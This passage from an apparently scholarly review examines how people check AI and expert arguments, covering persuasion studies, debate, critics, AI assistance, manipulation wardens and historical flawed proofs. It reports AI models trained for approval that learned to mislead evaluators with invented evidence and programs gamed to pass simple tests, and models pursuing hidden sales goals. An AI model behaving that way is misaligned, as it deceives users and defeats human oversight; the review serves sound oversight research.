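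Some of the advantage may come from the AI abandoning its position. In the first three experiments, the model did this in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue that the sourdough starter was half its day-10 size on day 5. GPT-5, the newer model used in the fourth experiment, never abandoned a position in 702 conversations, though the researchers had also removed the sourdough question. If newer models are better at sticking to a false position, listeners will get help from such reversals less often.

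Being right helped human advisers more clearly than it helped the AI. Human advisers persuaded 65% of the people who disagreed with them when they argued for the true answer and 33% when they argued for the false one. Their rate was lowest, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves. In the same experiment, the AI persuaded 78% with the true answer and 63% with the false one, a difference that could be due to chance.

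Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at resisting bad advice about it. Those who said they liked thinking hard were slightly better, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in their questionnaire score.

These experiments involved five short conversations in one session, and most of the participants were students at a single American university. Participants earned no more for being right, so they may have tried less hard than people making a medical or financial decision. The researchers also chose which side the adviser argued, whereas an AI system's errors in ordinary use are mostly unintended. People may also consult the same system hundreds of times, which would give them more chances to discover that it is unreliable, though many of its mistakes could still go unconfirmed.

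### When a mistake should reduce trust

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the adviser made its mistakes on the same kind of question that participants had to answer next, so they were clearly right to lose trust in it. It is harder to decide whether to trust an AI system that makes a silly mistake on an easy task and then gives advice on a difficult one. That depends on whether the system is still more likely than the person alone to be right about the difficult task.

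Suppose good advisers are right about 90% of hard questions and poor ones about 50%, and a user thinks hers is equally likely to be either. She expects it to be right 70% of the time and would be right 60% of the time working alone, so she should follow it. Then it makes a mistake on an easy question. If 5% of good advisers and 30% of poor ones would have made that mistake, the chance that hers is good falls to 14%. Its expected accuracy on hard questions falls to 56%, which is below her own 60%, so she should go back to her own judgement.

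If instead 20% of good advisers would have made the mistake, because even the best ones have odd gaps in their abilities, the chance that hers is good falls only to 40%, and its expected accuracy to 66%. That is still higher than her own accuracy, so if she stops listening she will lose about six correct answers in every hundred. The mistake is equally embarrassing in both cases, but it should change her behaviour only if good advisers rarely make mistakes like it.

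*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) studied what participants expected of themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They also tended to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. Someone with these expectations will take a silly mistake as a sign of general incompetence and one brilliant answer as a reason to trust the system with everything.

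People may also overestimate how much AI systems resemble them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment didn't test beliefs about which tasks are difficult, but if people likewise assume that AI systems find the same tasks hard as they do, they will be too alarmed when a system fails at an easy task and too reassured when it succeeds at a hard one. Neither finding establishes how often people reject good advice as a result.

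In the last conversation of the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers with a perfect record persuaded only 51% of participants, compared with 90% for AI advisers with the same record. The human advisers often gave bad reasons for right answers. When defending the true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. The AI did so in about 5%, and usually got only a detail wrong, such as how high Everest would be if the Earth were the size of a billiard ball. The researchers suggest that the human advisers got less credit for being right because of their explanations. If so, obvious errors made people discount advisers who deserved more trust, while subtler ones did the AI little harm. But the two kinds of adviser also differed in fluency and knowledge, so this remains a guess.

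### A model trained for approval

An AI system can become good at defending wrong answers without being told to defend them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or "reinforcement learning from human feedback", is a common form of training for approval.

The researchers trained two small language models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. In one version of the experiment, they trained it to get high scores from a scoring model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments. In another, the scoring model imitated the preferences of ordinary users comparing chatbots. The other small model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because they had noticed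 that people check programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged the models' work from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

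| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong both before and after training, then at the rates in the first row, evaluators would accept 205 wrong answers before and about 326 after. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so the rise isn't due to the trained model failing on different questions. In the first version of the passage task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 43% before training to 59% after, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

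The model's errors were more subtle after training. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or contained fallacies that evaluators recognized. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were harder to see, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but after training some passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on tests.

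In this experiment, approval training made errors harder to catch without making them much rarer, so people missed more of them. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same problem in AI research. In the experiment, the problem came from rewarding approval. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

The experiment shows that training for approval can have this effect, but it is poor evidence of how strong the effect is in current systems. Both models were tiny by current standards, the evaluators worked alone under strict time limits, and the reward for programs was deliberately crude. Developers can now also check much more of the work automatically.

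### Persuasion by quantity

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models talk with British adults about political issues and try to change their opinions. For each reply, a model wrote at least 12 drafts, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. In the formal model, this kind of selection makes a convincing argument weak evidence.

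With openly available models, selection moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. This fits the formal model, in which fifty drafts that succeed or fail together are no better than one.

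Across all the experiments, which included nearly 77,000 participants and 707 issues, the AI was most persuasive when instructed to give people plenty of facts and evidence. But this instruction also made the best persuaders less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it made an average of 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate. Participants in the most persuasive conditions therefore received six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

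The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Training models to copy successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. A developer may therefore be able to make an AI system more truthful without losing persuasiveness, but someone who cares only about persuasion has little reason to try.

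If quantity is what persuades, an AI system should have an advantage over even the best human arguers, because it writes much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by comparing AI with 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI was also more persuasive than ordinary volunteers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and professional charity canvassers.

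Most of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. They improved slightly, if at all. But when the researchers made the AI write messages as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over them disappeared. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation, compared with about 12 when its messages were shortened and slowed. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a listener who spent all of it checking the 37 claims would have had about 23 seconds for each.

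Listeners barely noticed when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly the listener felt it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

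These experiments show how well AI persuades people but not how often it leads them to false conclusions, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't a mistake in the way that accepting a faulty program is. The inaccurate claims are more relevant evidence of how often AI misleads people. The researchers also paid the participants, whereas many people at home would stop reading long before the thirty-seventh claim.

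The effects had also faded by the follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. This is reassuring for elections that are months away, but less so for oversight, because a checker usually approves or rejects work on the same day they read a convincing argument for it.

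### Judging by appearance

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots' answers in three rounds. The evaluators often confused qualities such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluent language, clear structure and plausible-looking citations, and let well-written wrong answers pass.

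The researchers changed both the rating forms and the tasks between rounds, so either could have caused the drift towards surface cues. Tiredness may also have contributed. But the cues match what Wen and colleagues saw. In one of their examples, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the statistics seemed to prove it.

Flattery may be another such cue. Jones and colleagues found that when the AI flattered a participant in its first message, its odds of changing that person's mind were about 2.5 times as high, even after accounting for how much the participant initially disagreed. They didn't assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations could explain the difference. Flattery isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 flattered people much less often than the older model and still persuaded most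 of them.

Good prose and a list of references are weak evidence of care when they take no effort to produce, as was the meaningless equation that impressed readers without mathematical training. A language model writes fluently whether or not it is right. Unlike the other cues, citations are something a reader can test, by opening the source to see whether it exists and supports the claim. At 23 seconds per claim, though, she would have to choose which citations to look up.

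## Experiments on helping the judge with critics, debate and AI assistance

A listener with 23 seconds for each claim would do much better if she knew which claims to check. Another AI system might help her find them by criticising the work, arguing the other side, preparing part of the answer or warning her during the conversation. But that system can make mistakes too, and a listener who relies on it may miss errors she would have caught on her own.

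Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose an aid leads people to correct ten wrong answers and abandon ten right ones. Their average accuracy stays the same, but they now make different mistakes, perhaps the ones made by the AI system they are supposed to check.

### Training a critic

A critic is a language model that describes the flaws in a piece of work. Developers often first train it to imitate good criticisms of answers with known mistakes. They can then reward it when its verdict is right, or when the model that wrote the answer uses the criticism to produce a correct answer.

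Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries, and its criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for code, using bugs that people had planted and described. Their critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. A reviewer working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms, so the human mainly helped by filtering out bugs that didn't exist.

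Critics can also be too lenient. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that criticises its own answers to mathematics problems. After learning by imitation, it marked 4% of answers as wrong, when 29% were. It caught 11% of the wrong ones. Rewarding accurate criticism raised the share it marked as wrong to 21%. Even if all those verdicts were right, it would have missed more than a quarter of the wrong answers.

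A critic can judge an answer correctly without helping to improve it. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics trained by imitation judged answers more accurately than models criticising their own work, but often gave vague suggestions or repeated the problem, and the answers barely improved. *Critique-RL* (2025) sensibly trains critics in two stages, because a critic that could spot an error after the first stage still sometimes gave bad advice about fixing it. In a sample of 600 criticisms from the fully trained critic, 96% gave the right verdict. But the researchers sampled only criticisms that had led to a correct answer, so the figure doesn't measure how often the critic misses or invents flaws.

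Specific criticism matters even more to a human judge, who otherwise has to search the whole argument herself.

Training critics on artificial mistakes may prepare them poorly for real ones. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) tests critics that look for a model's mistakes in reading tables. Training on a model's real mistakes raised a critic's F1 score, which combines its detection rate with the share of its objections that are right, from 69.5% to 78.2%. Training on artificial mistakes produced larger gains on familiar material but made the critic worse in less familiar settings, such as questions about finance. The critic may have learned what the artificial mistakes looked like rather than how to check a table.

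### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

A critic only has to attack an answer, but each side in a debate also has to defend one. To test whether debate helps the judge, researchers need questions that they know the answers to, and that the debaters can answer but the judge can't. They have mostly used questions about long stories, letting the debaters read the whole story and the judge little or none of it.

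The first results were disappointing. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and a choice of two answers. Some also saw passages that writers had selected as evidence for each answer, and some saw the passages plus a written argument for each side. The passages made people more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help further.

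The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. Judges now had up to five minutes for each judgement. With only the selected passages, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and declined to answer the rest. With arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that debate helped.

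Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges couldn't open the story. In each debate, two debaters argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from a university debating team. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

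Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the conversations with one adviser. Advisers defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the judges' mistakes with one adviser, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the crucial evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to reveal it.

The debates in this experiment were longer, more interactive and more skilled than the earlier ones, which could explain some of the improvement. But the two experiments also tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best quotations, whereas Michael and colleagues tested whether a second advocate helps a judge who depends on the first for all her evidence. Both results can be right, because debate may help mainly by bringing out evidence that the judge would otherwise never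 see.

An experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), with a language model as judge, supports this. The judge got 56.7% of the harder questions right after hearing one adviser, 62.0% after hearing a separate adviser for each side, and 65.7% after a debate. On easier questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Most of the gain came from hearing both sides, and rebuttals helped only on the harder questions.

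How much debate helps the judge depends on the skill of both debaters. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, judges did about equally well with a debate (78%) and a single adviser (80%). GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended one. Khan and colleagues (2024) later found, also using stories hidden from the judge, that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. If both debaters become more persuasive, the honest one may gain more because the evidence supports its answer.

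Better debaters don't remove every source of error. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study got roughly 25 debates wrong. In nearly half of these, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring a second round would be an easy improvement.

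### Debates about real controversies

In most real disputes, no story is hidden from the judge, and she often already has an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged specific factual claims before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with one copy, which defended the truth half the time. In both settings, GPT-4o could cite scientific sources.

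Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. For people with mainstream views, the published figures can also be used to separate the mistakes each method corrected from those it caused.

| People with mainstream views | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After a debate | 43% | 13% |
| After talking to one adviser | 42% | 36% |

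Debate was much less likely to turn judges away from right answers, because someone was there to defend them, but it was no better at correcting mistakes. There was no clear difference between the two methods for sceptics, so this protection may depend on what the judge already believes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested more recent AI debaters on obscure scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They made sure about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. After reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser again produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

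The 16-point gain probably overstates the debate's effect. Participants chose between two statements about unfamiliar subjects, so many were probably guessing. A group of guessers that happened to get 41% right the first time would get about 50% the second time, on average, without any help. The final 57.6% is only about 8 points above chance. Combining several judges' votes after the debate gave 62.5% accuracy, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Discussing the question together afterwards didn't improve accuracy further.

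Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with language models, which would make oversight much cheaper. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, though that could be chance. When seven copies of one model discussed their verdicts, copies in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, where those in the minority gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time. Copies of a model may fail to correct each other for the same reason that their agreement is weak evidence.

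Developers could use debate to help a person judge one answer, and also to decide what to reward in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the use in training, with a judge that sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. It also cites tests of several methods for overseeing a system stronger than its overseer. Debate did best at a given gap in strength, but every method became less successful as the gap grew.

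### Help that hides the model's errors

While debate and criticism give the judge reasons to doubt an answer, other tools help her produce one. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

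The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

People were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the divided tasks. These overall changes are small, but the changes are much larger when the questions are split by whether the same model got them right or wrong when it answered alone. The table shows this split, with the published rates converted into right answers per 1,000 questions.

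| Help | Right where the model was wrong | Right where the model was right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 127 | 498 | 625 |
| List of answers from Sonnet | 71 | 546 | 617 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 132 | 493 | 625 |
| Tasks divided by Gemini | 80 | 565 | 645 |

On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they had its list. On the questions Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they had its help. Gemini's help is a modest improvement for someone who only wants an answer, but for oversight it is worse than no help, because people lost about 40% of the cases in which they could have corrected the model.

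Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On a set of questions about lying models, people picked from a list of Sonnet's answers without seeing which one Sonnet preferred. When the preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time, presumably because the wrong answer came with more convincing reasons. With the divided tasks, people often had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the tasks.

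Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The answers the models gave alone also didn't always match the advice people saw, partly because the models could search the web for some of those answers but not when helping. Still, with both kinds of help, people gave more right answers where the model was right and fewer where it was wrong.

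In principle, people and models could do much better together. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided humans would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried many rules for choosing between them, mostly based on how confident each was, but on average even the best rules did no better than always using the more accurate of the two.

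### Help with the evidence attached

A study of court papers had a much better result. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, an American court can decide for the creditor by "default judgment", but staff must first check that the papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused it.

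They then trained 66 law students and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended a verdict and linked it to quotations or tables in the case file, which the student could open and read. Students with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement.

Students with the assistant also missed fewer defects. The published rates imply that they missed 14 of 89, while students without it missed 22. False alarms fell even more, from about 145 to about 75. Six of the eight additional defects caught concerned one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did. So there is good evidence that the assistant prevented false alarms, but weaker evidence that it helped students catch defects in general.

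One reason for the better result is that the legal assistant was usually right. Its accuracy averaged about 93% across the seven requirements, ranging from 87% to 98%, while Sonnet was right on only 65% of questions that Shi and colleagues had chosen to be hard. If people responded to any assistant as they did to Sonnet's list, their accuracy would rise by 7.3 points where it was right and fall by 16.1 points where it was wrong. With an assistant that was right 93% of the time, they would gain about 68 right answers per 1,000 and lose about 11, a net gain of nearly 6 points. Given the same responses, help would raise average accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than about 69% of the time, even though people would catch fewer of its errors.

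The students' gain could therefore have come mostly from agreeing with a good assistant. Worledge and colleagues checked for this and found that students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that students without it would have avoided. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, which suggests they weren't just copying it.

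The quotations probably helped. Finding the date of a last payment in a 55-page file takes a while, but checking a quoted date takes seconds. Errors fell most on requirements that involved searching for such facts. By contrast, judging a reason why a model seems deceptive may be as hard as answering the original question. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. But the legal study didn't test an assistant without quotations, so the effect of the quotations can't be separated from the effect of the assistant's accuracy.

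Help can also mislead people when it repeats what they already know. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent of her own evidence. Suppose one clue favours an answer by 4 to 1 and another counts against it by 6 to 1. The odds are then 4 to 6, so the answer has a 40% chance of being right and she should reject it. An AI system that uses only the first clue recommends the answer. If she counts that clue again, the odds become 16 to 6, and she accepts the answer with 73% confidence although she has learned nothing new.

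Under this model, trusting the AI too little can partly make up for double counting, but it does harm when the AI knows things the person doesn't. In data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions, Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave AI advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. AI assistance still raised their accuracy by 21 points, though GPT-4o would have done better alone. Mistrust helps oversight only if people mostly mistrust the answers that are wrong.

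### Making the work easier to check

Developers can also train models to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers rewarded a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and used those solutions to improve the verifier.

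During training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. This is encouraging if developers can reward a system only for right answers. If they can't, the same pressure to satisfy the checker could accidentally produce a sneaky prover, as approval training did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. The method therefore suits mathematics and code much better than philosophy or forecasts about dangerous systems.

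### Warning the listener

Conversations with an AI often end in a decision before anyone can review them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second AI model that reads the conversation and privately warns the user about possible manipulation. The warden can't block the other model's messages or access its private reasoning.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI system's help, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the system had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund. People made the choice that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator, so a checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks. The warden helped least with hiring, where the 19-point reduction could be due to chance. A reasonable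 discussion of two candidates' strengths looks much like an attempt to promote the worse one.

The warden also raised false alarms about honest systems, which reduced the share of people who made the recommended choice by 8.6 percentage points. This harm was small compared with the benefit in the experiment, where half of the conversations involved manipulation. If only 1% did, the warden would prevent about 3 or 4 successful manipulations in 1,000 conversations and turn about 85 people away from good advice. At these rates, it would prevent more bad choices than it caused only if at least a fifth of conversations were manipulative. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but some of the false alarms did little harm. When an honest coding system asked for access to a folder, for instance, wary users often offered to send the particular files it needed.

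### Confidence without better checking

People can become more confident in an answer without having checked it any better. In the COVID-19 experiment, people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the advice or debate gained about twice as much confidence from a single adviser as from a debate. People who worked on Gemini's divided tasks also reported more confidence. A rule that compared the person's confidence with Gemini's to choose between their answers therefore picked the person's answer more often, but the combined answers were no more accurate.

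Debate makes judges' confidence a better guide to accuracy, though not a very good one. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the most confident 28% of judgements after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements.

The aids that make subtle errors visible give the checker something she can test, such as a line of code that fails or a quotation that doesn't match the claim. A specific criticism can do this, and so can a debate if the honest side finds the decisive evidence. A list of plausible answers or a pre-filled form mostly gives her something to agree with. A warden's warning may make her look again, but she still has to find out whether it is right. Even an honest critic or debater couldn't tell her where to look in an obfuscated argument, and none of these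 experiments tested whether people could be helped to reject one.

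## Case histories of flawed arguments that passed expert review

Participants in the experiments had minutes or hours to find a mistake. In several well-documented cases, mathematicians and physicists missed a flaw for decades while teaching the argument and building on it.

### Von Neumann on hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. Some physicists hoped that further facts, called hidden variables, determined each result in advance. In a 1932 book, John von Neumann, one of the most admired mathematicians of the century, gave a proof that seemed to rule this out.

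In quantum mechanics, for any two measurable quantities A and B, the average of A + B always equals the average of A plus the average of B. Von Neumann's proof assumes that the same rule holds for a group of particles whose hidden variables are all identical. Every measurement of A on such a group would give the same result, so the average is that result. The rule then requires individual results to add in the same way.

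Measuring an electron's spin in one direction gives either +1 or −1, in suitable units, and so does measuring it at right angles to that direction. Physicists can also measure the sum of these two quantities, along the diagonal, and it always comes out as +1.414 or −1.414 (plus or minus the square root of 2). But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. If the value of the sum must always equal the two separate values added together, nothing can have fixed all three results in advance.

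The flaw is in the rule, because each measurement needs the apparatus at a different angle. Nobody can make all three at once on the same electron, and there is no reason the three results should add up. The averages can still add up. If physicists prepare electrons so that the diagonal measurement always gives +1.414, each of the other two gives +1 about 85% of the time and −1 about 15% of the time, for an average of 0.707. Those two averages add up to 1.414, although no single electron's results could.

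Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, published this objection in 1935. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored her for nearly 30 years and went on citing the proof. John Bell, who didn't know of her work, found the same gap and published it in 1966. David Bohm had countered the proof in 1952 by publishing a working theory with hidden variables, but he had not made the faulty step widely known. Hermann's obscurity, von Neumann's reputation and the fact that most physicists already liked his conclusion probably all contributed to the delay, though one case can't show which mattered most.

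Some philosophers deny that von Neumann made a mistake. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that von Neumann meant to exclude only theories that represent quantities the way quantum mechanics does, and that Bell had misread him. Dennis Dieks extended this defence to Hermann's criticism in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018). *Homer nodded* (2018) replies that Hermann and Bell read him correctly. The two sides agree that the proof doesn't exclude every hidden-variable theory, but disagree about whether von Neumann thought it did. Either way, many physicists believed for three decades in a stronger conclusion than the argument supports.

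### Kempe's four colours

In 1879, Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years.

Kempe started from the fact that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. His method was to remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. If its neighbours used only three colours, it could take the fourth. If they used all four, Kempe had to free one.

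Suppose there are four neighbours, with red opposite blue. Kempe started with the red one and found every country reachable from it through only red and blue countries. Swapping red and blue throughout this chain never makes two adjacent countries match. The swap turns the red neighbour blue, which frees red unless the chain also includes the blue neighbour. In that case the chain separates the other two neighbours, so he could safely swap their colours on one side of it instead.

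A country with five neighbours can have two red ones, so Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap is safe on its own, but the first can recolour part of the chain of countries that was supposed to contain the second. The second swap then spreads past that chain and turns another neighbour red. Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries in 1890 on which this happens.

Heawood's map shows that Kempe's method can fail to find a four-colouring even when one exists. The theorem is true, so nobody could have exposed the flaw in the proof by finding a map that needs five colours. Readers who tried simple maps would also have seen the method work, just as the proof about horses works for five horses. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer to check a long list of cases. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, recalls the long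 debate that followed about whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof.

### Voevodsky's two mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. The first was in a paper from 1993. While lecturing on it in 1999 and 2000, he discovered that the proof of a key lemma, a smaller result that the main ones depended on, was wrong and that the lemma couldn't be salvaged as stated. He proved a weaker version that was good enough, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

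Several groups had studied the 1993 paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. Voevodsky said this happened because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, comes from someone they trust and looks like arguments they know to be correct.

The second error lasted longer. In 1991 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about the mathematics of shapes. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that it couldn't be true, but he didn't identify the faulty step in the proof. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered such objections and convinced themselves that none applied. Outsiders could see that either the theorem or Simpson's argument was wrong, but not which. Voevodsky believed the theorem until 2013.

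He began using a proof assistant and spent much of his remaining career developing foundations for mathematics that would make such programs easier to use.

### A disputed step in the abc conjecture

In all these cases, mathematicians eventually agreed on what the argument failed to prove. They still disagree about Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which he posted in 2012 as four papers totaling more than 500 pages.

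The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. It relates c to the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, far more than 21. For 3 + 125 = 128, they are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. Roughly, the conjecture is that cases like the second, where c is much larger than the product, are rare.

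Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 has a gap that small changes can't repair. Mochizuki's theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares quantities across them. Scholze and Stix argued that if one makes these comparisons consistently, the crucial inequality no longer proves anything useful. Mochizuki replied that they had reached this result by treating copies as identical when the proof depends on keeping them distinct.

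In 2021, a journal published by Mochizuki's institute printed the papers. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication changed few minds, and Scholze repeated his objection in a review the same year. In 2024 Kirti Joshi, a mathematician in Arizona, offered what he considered a repaired version of the theory, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepted it.

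The critics named a step in Mochizuki's proof and explained what they think is wrong with it, as a refutation requires. The dispute is still unsettled because experts disagree about what the step means. A novice can count supporters on each side, but many who accept the proof worked closely with Mochizuki, so their opinions are not independent.

### AI proofs read by people who know the problem

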